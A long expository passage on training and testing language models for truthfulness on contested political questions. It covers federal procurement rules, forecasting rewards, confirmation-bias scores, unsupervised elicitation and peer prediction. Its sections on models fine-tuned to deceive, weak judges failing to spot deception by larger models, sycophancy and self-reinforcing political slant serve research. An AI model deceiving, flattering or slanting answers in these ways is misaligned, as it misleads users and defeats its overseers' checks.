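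Stray and colleagues chose questions about policy, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluded factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, their standard could reward error. If the evidence gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and one camp puts the chance at 10% and the other at 90%, the answer that offends both equally is probably near 50%. A balanced answer would also give the weaker case as much space as the stronger one.

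Stray and colleagues criticise the political-bias tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for looking only at the American liberal–conservative divide, leaving out human ratings and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "bias". In a common design, the prompt pair, the tester gives the model mirrored requests from each side, such as to argue that California's wage rise cost jobs and to argue that it did not. The tester then compares the two answers for length, quality and willingness to help. A model could pass by arguing both cases equally well with invented figures, and an accurate model could fail because the better-supported case will usually cite more evidence.

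The United States government requires the language models it buys to be accurate and neutral. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slant learned from labels is usually unintentional, so that ban would not cover it, but the truth-seeking principle could if the slant makes factual answers false.

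The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for scores on honesty and accuracy and for the results of bias tests, such as those using prompt pairs. The memo does not prescribe a test or specify whose answers should count as correct.

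That omission matters once a contract depends on the answer. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new Pentagon guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles. If the output said that California's wage rise cost no jobs, an official would have to decide whether to judge it against Dube's estimate or the one by Clemens and colleagues.

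The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has moved towards requiring accuracy alone. Its latest contract clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause still requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and models must acknowledge uncertainty. It also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. For example, if a model remarked unprompted that a wage rise led to job losses, one official might consider the remark relevant evidence while another considered it ideology.

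## Can truthfulness be carried over to contested questions that have no labels?

When nobody can supply trustworthy labels for a disputed question, a developer can train the model on questions that anyone can check and hope it becomes truthful on disputed ones too. The developer can also train the model to give answers that are consistent with each other, on the theory that a consistent set of beliefs is more likely to be true. Training on consistency alone is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model knows without labels. Both approaches work on some standard tests, but neither has proved reliable on political questions.

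### Training on forecasts

The label for a forecast is what actually happens, so raters' opinions cannot bias it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability of future events, using the negative Brier score as the reward.

When the model failed to state a usable probability, a strict rule scored the answer −1, the same as being certain and wrong. A softer rule scored it −0.25, which is what a forecast of 50% scores whatever the outcome. A well-calibrated model loses at most 0.25 on average by forecasting honestly, so it gains nothing under the softer rule by omitting the probability. An overconfident model can gain by omitting it, because its forecasts may lose more than 0.25 on average.

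*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from training on outcomes at 5–10%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. It also warns that models can drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100% after enough passes through the training questions. The models probably begin to memorise the outcomes, and once a model knows an outcome, an extreme forecast scores better than an uncertain one. Stopping the training early is one remedy.

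Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a related risk that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a high forecast, even if it was poor. Over many questions, poor reasoning should lose more reward than it gains, so the method needs a large supply of questions. OpenForecaster, a project in their survey, generated tens of thousands from news reports.

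*FutureWorld* (2026) uses questions that are still open when the model answers them. The model searches for evidence, states a probability and receives its reward once the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* saved a copy of the model after each of eight days of training, tested every copy on the same 500 questions, and found that training improved the forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that most earlier training treats each forecast as an isolated judgement made on a single date. Its method follows an event across several dates, with different information available at each, and uses the outcome to train all the forecasts. This comes closer to teaching a model how to revise a belief as evidence arrives.

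Forecasts rarely settle disputes about causes, such as the one over California's wage rise. Training a model to forecast can therefore help with these disputes only if it also makes the model better at weighing evidence, or more likely to report unwelcome conclusions, on questions that no event will settle.

### How far the training carries over

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study by an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow posted on the forum LessWrong, looked for this kind of transfer. The author calls it stage-setting work and warns against treating it as conclusive. "Truth-seeking" here means a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge what it absorbed in training. A model trained on church texts in 1543 might honestly report that the Sun goes round the Earth, but a truth-seeking model would also check which theory better predicts the observations.

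In one experiment, reinforcement learning with a Brier reward improved a model's event forecasts more than imitation training (fine-tuning on example answers). Reinforcement learning made the model better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call resolution. Someone who says 30% for every event, when 30% of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Imitation training improved resolution less and made calibration worse.

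Training on forecasts also somewhat reduced what the author calls over-optimising for acceptability, or shaping an answer to avoid offence at the expense of the evidence. The reward was unrelated to this measure. In the author's example, a model asked to design a sport in which men and women would perform equally well on average cannot do so if it avoids naming the relevant physical differences.

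This is the study's most encouraging result for contested questions, but it depends on another language model's ratings. The best rating method had a correlation of about 0.6 with human judgments on a set of difficult conceptual questions. It is unclear whether that agreement would hold if developers trained models to score well under this method.

For questions without an outcome, the study tries a different reward. The author lists the considerations in a human-written answer and rewards the model according to the share that its own reasoning mentions. Suppose an essay on California's wage rise discusses job counts, working hours and menu prices. A model that covers two of the three gets two-thirds of the reward, whichever conclusion it reaches. Adding points that the essay missed doesn't reduce the reward, whereas imitation training would discourage it. If all the essays came from one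 side, however, the model would have no incentive to look for the other side's points.

The coverage reward greatly improved the model's results on other subjects and measures, mainly because the model learned to use much longer reasoning. The model also began to write its answers like forecasting reports, with stated probabilities, although neither the questions nor the reward called for them. It became better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them. Training for coverage first and then on forecasts worked poorly, even though the two skills seem complementary.

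Overall, training on one measure of truth-seeking transferred weakly to others, and it was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two pairs of measures showed substantial transfer, and in each pair both measures covered the same subject. For example, training for accuracy on forecasts made the model's beliefs about forecasts more consistent. In another comparison, system prompts that made models more accurate on forecasts did not tend to make them more accurate at predicting which academic papers a conference would accept. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model trained to forecast well will judge disputed economics well. The companion post *Gym like environment for LM truth seeking* provides code for the rewards and tests, which should help others check these results.

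### A test for confirmation bias

One of the study's measures, from *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), needs no correct answers. It relies instead on a property of rational belief. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the wage rise reduced employment. If its further reasoning can be expected to raise that to 80%, the model's initial estimate should already be 80%. Reasoning may move a rational estimate up or down, but the expected change, given the starting point, is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

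To test a model, He and colleagues record its belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in belief = constant + M × initial belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, so reasoning reinforces the initial view. With a score of 0.10, two claims that start at 30% and 80% are on average 55 points apart after one step, up from 50.

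The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three system prompts. The questions were forecasts, posts from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions) and decisions on academic papers. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.04 on forecasts, 0.09 on academic papers and 0.10 on r/ChangeMyView. For every model and prompt, it was higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasts, so the bias was worse on the questions where outcomes cannot correct it.

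Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no system prompt. On forecasts, setups whose scores were further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He et al. say they did not demonstrate this link for academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

A good Martingale Score does not rule out a political slant. If reasoning adds five points to the probability of every claim favouring one side, whatever the initial probability, the five points go into the constant and M stays at zero. A tester could detect the slant by fitting the line separately for claims that favour each side and comparing the constants. A model that never revises its probabilities also scores zero, however wrong they are. A developer who used the score as a training objective, as He and colleagues suggest,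 would therefore need to combine it with some reward for accuracy.

### Letting the model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and use consistency to create the training labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

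The sum measures mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label at a time, shows a base model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The number α, which the researchers initially set at 50, controls the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty for contradictions. The penalty is needed because a set in which every claim has the same label is also easy to predict.

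The search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step the algorithm picks a claim, labelled or unlabelled, and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled claims. If this contradicts another label, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score. It then compares the whole set with the previous version and keeps any improvement. It sometimes keeps a worse set too, especially early on, which helps it escape a poor start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

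Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with pairs such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling both true, and their opposites false, fits a single idea of harmlessness that the model already has, so each label helps predict the others.

The same logic could favour a political line over the truth. Take two claims, that California's wage rise caused no job losses and that rent control does not reduce the supply of housing. Suppose that in the model's training texts, people who accept one claim accept the other 80% of the time, and people who reject one reject the other just as often. Labelling both claims true gives a sum of 2 × ln 0.8 = −0.45, while labelling one true and the other false gives 2 × ln 0.2 = −3.22. If the first claim is true and the second false, the correct labels score much worse than labels that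 follow a party line.

On standard tests, ICM did very well. The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
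| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The supplied labels were correct, except in the third task, where each was one person's judgement. Wen and colleagues included the blog task because models do it far better than people, who scored about 60%. On that task, ICM came close to matching training on correct labels, even though human raters could not have provided those labels.

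The researchers also trained a reward model with ICM and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. An earlier version of the paper from Anthropic reported a stronger result, in which an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. In both cases another Claude reward model scored the assistants, so the results measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standards more than truthfulness.

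ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones that stand out in how it already sorts the material, so consistency could not reveal the researchers' undisclosed rule.

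*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, proving that this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model's initial probabilities already approximate the process that generates the data well. If pretraining has left the model with a slant on minimum wages, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training for coherence will remove it.

### Simpler methods, and doubts about the results

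ICM may have succeeded partly because the tests were easy. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared it with methods that need less computation on the same datasets. Showing a base model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what the task was.

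Adding two other steps closed 83–100% of the gap. The first, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the labelled examples for the next. The second removes contradictions between rounds. But with about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, training on correct labels worked better than training on the model's own. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, and that its own labels cannot do this.

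They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. Without correct labels, a developer would not have known when to stop. A commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, who mentored follow-up work, later became more sceptical that ICM succeeds because of mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues regard as the most important part of the method.

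The result on common misconceptions matters most for contested questions, because a model has to reject widely held beliefs to do well. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset leaks information. The rule groups answers that are all true or all false, so a model that recognises one obvious falsehood can infer that the rest of its group is false too. Some of the 90.9% may come from this grouping, which nobody could provide for a real dispute.

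Other label-free methods sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. But *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that one majority-vote method improved a model at first, then collapsed in longer runs.

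Taking a majority vote, like averaging, does not remove systematic error. If a model answers in 80% of its samples that the wage rise caused no job losses, training on the majority answer pushes that share towards 100%, whether or not the answer is true.

### When political leaning stands out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on data designed to be harder. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which had produced similarly accurate labels at much lower cost.

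They also tested linear probes, which are simple formulas that compute a truth score from a model's activations. One method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), adds "True" and then "False" to the same claim and records the activations each time. It then looks for a formula that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A probe that detects truth can meet this requirement, but a probe that detects which political side an answer suits can also meet it perfectly, because calling "the wage rise cost jobs" true suits one side and calling it false suits the other.

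Another probe, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction in which the paired activations differ most. The researchers also trained a probe with correct labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the harder material to represent training on checkable questions. All the methods used base models that answered immediately, without written reasoning.

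The political test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Each had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to classify the statements by either leaning or accuracy. With the leaning prompt, every method produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy. With the accuracy prompt, every kind of method still did so except an ensemble that combined the scores of many PCA probes.

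The probe trained on number comparisons also failed this test, so the problem also affects methods that use labels. But comparing numbers differs greatly from judging political claims, and training on settled political facts might transfer better. A model with eight billion weights may also contain little information about whether individual politicians' claims are true, while the politicians' leaning is easy to recognise from the wording. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better.

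Other tests support the idea that these methods find whatever stands out most. The researchers gave the model pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor favoured one, chosen at random. With this remark, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Unsupervised elicitation can therefore pick up sycophancy as well as a shared slant.

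The researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. This included the PCA ensemble that had resisted political leaning, so a developer cannot rely on any single method.

### Confidence where there is no fact to know

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could distinguish factual questions from questions of value, this time using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give high truth scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims.

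They measured how well each method ranked the mathematical solutions by the probability that a correct one scored higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some methods exceeded 0.8. To compare confidence on the two kinds of claim, the researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores ÷ variance of all the scores

with equal weight on mathematics and politics. If the political scores all sit at the average of the mathematics scores, the result is 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, it is 50%.

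Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. When a method gives mathematical and political claims the same average score, a result of 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds as much variance as the mathematical ones, so the method treats opinions almost as confidently as arithmetic. A method can also get a low result by giving mathematics and politics different average scores. CCS failed this way because it separated the claims by dataset.

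Bootstrapping failed in a more troubling way. It ranked the mathematical solutions well. But Canavan and colleagues report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Because each round uses the previous round's answers as examples, an initial lean can come to determine every answer. The model then presents a political preference as fact to every user.

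The researchers also tried combining methods. They built ensembles of up to 256 probes, on the theory that at least some would track truth. One version gave each probe a positive or negative weight according to whether it agreed with the rest, and another gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. They also trained a single probe on the easy labels and the CCS objective together. These methods sometimes improved on existing methods, as the PCA ensemble did with the PolitiFact statements, but none brought relative confidence to 60%. One ensemble avoided some of the overconfidence seen in bootstrapping, but only by becoming worse at ranking the mathematics.

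Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on uneven data, in which at least 99% of the examples were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use those examples, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B one. Easy labels can evidently carry over to a very different task, but this depended on the model and did not extend to the political statements.

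A developer using these methods usually has no labels to check the results, so a failure could go unnoticed. Testing a method on a balanced set of settled political claims, like the one described earlier for measuring signed error, would at least show whether it was following the truth or a political leaning. The test would need labels even though the training doesn't, and the developer would still have to assume that a method that passed on settled claims would behave the same way on disputed ones.

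## Can models be rewarded by how well their answers predict one another's?

Peer prediction scores an answer by how it relates to other participants' answers, so it needs no label. Economists designed it for people, and researchers now use it to train and test language models. It can reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. But if most models believe the same falsehood, it rewards them for repeating it.

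### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a website collects restaurant reviews, and 80% of diners are satisfied. A diner who enjoyed a meal thinks there is an 85% chance that the next diner at the same restaurant will be satisfied. A diner who had a bad meal puts the chance at 60%, because most meals are good and this one may have been bad luck.

If the website pays $1 for every review that matches the next one, a diner who had a bad meal can expect 40 cents for saying so and 60 cents for saying it was good. Paying for agreement therefore rewards diners for giving the usual answer, whatever they experienced.

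*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes rewarding prediction instead. The diner still reports only "good" or "bad". The website uses that report to calculate the chance that the next review will be "good" (85% after a "good" report, 60% after a "bad" one), then scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule. The table shows a diner's expected points, calculated as 100 minus 100 times the Brier score.

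| The diner's meal | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 87 | 81 |
| Bad | 70 | 76 |

The honest report now pays best in both cases, provided the next diner is honest too. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The website must also know the 85% and 60% figures. In an earlier version, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) scored each buyer's report by how well it predicted a later buyer's. The 2005 journal version of *Eliciting Informative Feedback* notes that larger payments can also compensate reviewers for the effort of giving a careful review.

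This example has a second equilibrium besides honesty, in which every diner always writes "good". Each would then earn about 98 points, while honest diners average 85. Strangers might never coordinate on this, but models in training could drift into it.

### Paying for information

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a later form of peer prediction that removes this temptation. Each round involves three models. The source earns the score, the target is another participant answering the same question, and the expert tries to predict the target's answer. The source's score is

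log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

where both probabilities come from the expert and the logarithm is natural. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the source earns ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the source loses 0.92.

When every diner writes "good", the expert is already certain what the next review will be, so reading another one doesn't improve the prediction and the score is 0. Honest diners in the example would average about 0.03, which is higher but still small because one meal is only weak evidence about the next.

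The expert is a language model. It reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, which show how the two compare, and then the new question with the source's answer. A program computes the probability the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, repeats the calculation without the source's answers, and takes the difference. Every participant serves as source and target in turn, and its score is its average as a source. The method works on whole written arguments, whereas a majority vote needs a short list of possible answers.

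Qiu and colleagues give two theorems. The first assumes a common prior, meaning that all participants and experts start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers and differ only in the answer each one privately reaches. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer cannot add information about the target's answer, so it cannot raise the average score. But a dishonest equilibrium can score equally well. If all participants swapped "true" and "false" and the expert knew it, their answers would carry the same information.

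The second theorem does not assume a common prior, an assumption Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. It assumes instead that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population. It also assumes limits on how strongly one answer can predict another, and on how far two priors can differ on the probability that someone gives a certain answer. If the pool is large enough, then with high probability nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying while the others are honest. A lie tailored to one listener's preconceptions stops working when the audience is large and mixed. The more the priors disagree, the larger the pool must be. Both theorems are about whether participants answer honestly, and honest answers may still be false.

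### Undoing deception

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and set aside the correct answers. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million weights, about one-sixtieth the size of the participants.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy with direct preference optimisation on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. Choosing the pairs with a model judge that rated each answer directly worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion weights.

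The model could already answer many of these questions before it was trained to deceive, and other copies of it still answered them honestly. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore a model's habit of reporting what it knows. If a model is sincerely wrong, however, its copies are probably wrong in the same way, so their answers confirm the mistake. Peer-prediction training changed an ordinary Llama model little, as we would expect if the training mainly removes deception.

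### Weak experts and stronger models

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, model judges did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally improved as the gap widened. The trends were similar when the participants came from different model families, and when ordinary preference training had taught the deceptive model to mislead.

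Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can solve the case alone and learns little from a witness. A weak juror depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm.

Detecting deception is easier than detecting error. The researchers also correlated the scores with whether each answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of weights) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
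|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so their signs and how they compare matter more than their size. With the largest expert, peer prediction scored wrong answers higher than right ones on average. A developer would need some labelled questions to learn which expert works.

The results also depend on the subject. Average scores and average accuracy correlated at 0.80 across mathematics topics, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' priors differ less in science and mathematics, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorems' assumptions. Policy disputes are probably more like the subjects with low or negative correlations.

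The results also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one of the four participants was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. The method withstood a deceptive majority better with a much smaller expert. The theorems show only that no participant gains by lying alone, so they don't cover several participants lying together.

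### Other ways to use peers

*Peer Elicitation Games* applies the idea without changing any model's weights. In this method, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, one model writes answers and several others, the discriminators, mark each answer correct or incorrect. A program divides the questions into two halves. For each pair of discriminators and each half, it counts the four possible combinations of marks and calculates

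D = (both "correct") × (both "incorrect") − (only the first "correct") × (only the second "correct")

The reward is then the product of the two values of D. Suppose each half has 20 questions, and in each half two discriminators both mark 8 answers correct, both mark 8 incorrect, and disagree twice in each direction. D is then 64 − 4 = 60 in each half, and the reward is 3,600. A discriminator that marks everything correct gets D = 0, so its reward is 0.

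A discriminator that reverses every mark gets D = −60 in each half, and the product is again 3,600. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping each model's behaviour close to a reference, such as truthful reporting. That rules out reversal, but it requires starting with models that are already fairly truthful. The discriminators then adjust how they mark to increase their reward. The model that writes the answers is told to write for a label, either correct or incorrect, and is rewarded when the discriminators' majority verdict matches that label. A mistake shared by most discriminators therefore directly affects the writing model's reward.

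Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over earlier methods on tests of science and general academic knowledge. Some models with 7 billion weights matched or beat models with 65 billion.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do change the models' weights. Three small models solve a mathematics problem in turn, each reading the answers before its own, and the last answer is treated as the group's. The method measures how much each earlier answer helps its own model predict the group's answer, using the same difference of logarithms as above. Each model then trains on its own answer, with larger updates for answers that helped less. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

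It is unclear how much of this gain comes from peer prediction. As Feng and colleagues write the algorithm, an update makes a model more likely to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer predicted the group's least well. This is almost the reverse of rewarding predictive answers, although they describe the larger updates as corrections. The gain may come mainly from the other part of the method, in which the model that answers last trains on the group's answer. The models also practised on the test problems, though without the solutions.

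Researchers have also applied peer prediction to the web pages a search assistant summarises, giving more weight to pages whose claims other pages corroborate. Corroboration is good evidence when the pages are independent. If ten news sites repeat one think tank's estimate of California's job losses, their claims predict one another almost perfectly but are still only one estimate.

### A shared mistake earns the same score

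Models that learned from the same texts can resemble those ten sites. Suppose ten models answer the question about California's wage rise. Nine say it cost no jobs and one says employment fell. Before reading any answer, the expert assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. After reading one model's answer, it assigns a probability of 80% that another model agrees.

Each of the nine models that agree scores 0.47 against each of the other eight and −0.92 against the dissenter, an average of 0.32. The dissenter scores −0.92 against all nine. These scores are the same whether or not employment fell, because the truth is not an input to the formula. Preference training that favours high-scoring answers would teach all ten models to say that the wage rise did not reduce employment.

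Qiu and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-informed source may help the expert predict other participants' mistakes. The dissenter's answer could therefore earn a positive score, but only if the expert has learned from earlier questions that the dissenter is usually right and that the other models tend to make a certain error. If the other models make the same mistake every time, the expert already expects it and has nothing to learn from the dissenter.

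How often models share mistakes therefore matters a great deal. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They sampled 25 answers per model to each question and combined them in several ways, including majority vote and weighting by confidence. No method consistently did better than a single answer. On general facts, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left another's unchanged at 80%. On forecasts, no method did better than chance.

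On the expert questions, accuracy was as low as 5.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because there were only 35 expert questions and the makers of the exam they came from had discarded questions that leading models could answer. The other three sets had 100 questions each. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested voting rather than training with a peer-prediction reward, but both depend on how the models' errors are related.

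The most telling test gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one, although no choice could be correct. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than their general preferences for certain letters would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. An expert that learned this pattern would reward the models for predicting each other's answers to questions that have no correct answer.

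Other studies have found shared errors on real questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

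*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they made rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, averaging 30 models' estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Errors were about as closely correlated across model families as within them, so using models from several companies may not provide independent opinions. Discussion between models may not help either. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models became confident of false claims after exchanging views.

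### When a mixed panel helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports better results for agreement between models. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and a panel drawn from four model families chose among them. The panel members had solved the problem independently, without seeing the candidates. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among the 12 candidates. On graduate-level science questions, the improvement was only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

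The panel helps when the models' wrong answers differ. A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong rarely give the same answer, and agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct. Liu calls the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no method based on agreement can detect those errors. The floor was zero on the two sets of competition problems, 3% on the science questions and 14% on a broad multiple-choice test.

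A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all agree. Suppose each of four models is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.8% of claims. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the figure is 6.6% by Liu's formula. The difference in format may partly explain the contrast with the results of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who used only yes-or-no questions.

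A developer could therefore ask for a number or a detailed argument instead of a yes or no. If several models each estimate that California's wage rise reduced employment by 1.8%, their agreement is harder to dismiss than if they all say "yes", though they might all have read the same paper. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that agreement could be informative if the models' training were truly separate, or if developers added outside evidence or a checker trained on reliable labels.

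### Do opposed political camps fit the theory?

Opposed political camps violate the first theorem's common prior assumption. Supporters of intervention and supporters of free markets have different private information, but they also start from different views of what wage floors do and what other people are likely to say about them.

The second theorem allows for two camps, because a population may contain both. The participants and experts must then be representative draws from that population, and the pool must be larger the more the camps disagree. For example, one camp could give a 50% chance that another participant will report job losses while the other gives 0.5%, but the developer would need more models to accommodate this 100-fold difference. Existing models are unlikely to split evenly between the camps, since most of those that Lee and colleagues tested on economics leaned the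 same way.

Preference training also makes a different comparison from the theorem. The theorem compares the scores one participant would get by telling the truth and by lying. Preference training compares different participants' answers and reinforces whichever scored higher, so it can treat a sincere minority view like a lie. With the simple expert from the ten-model example, a split of seven to three gives the majority answer an average score of about 0.01 and the minority answer −0.61. A split of five to five gives both answers the same score, which favours neither but also provides no information about which is right.

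An expert that knew each camp's habits could do better. Suppose it expects the target, a model from the pro-intervention camp, to deny job losses 90% of the time. If the source, another model from that camp, denies them, the expert might raise that probability to 92%, and the source earns only 0.02 if the target denies them too. If the source instead reports job losses, the expert might raise the probability that the target will report them from 10% to 28%, and the source earns 1.03 if the target does. The source would then earn far more when the two models agree on a conclusion their camp dislikes than when they agree on one it welcomes.

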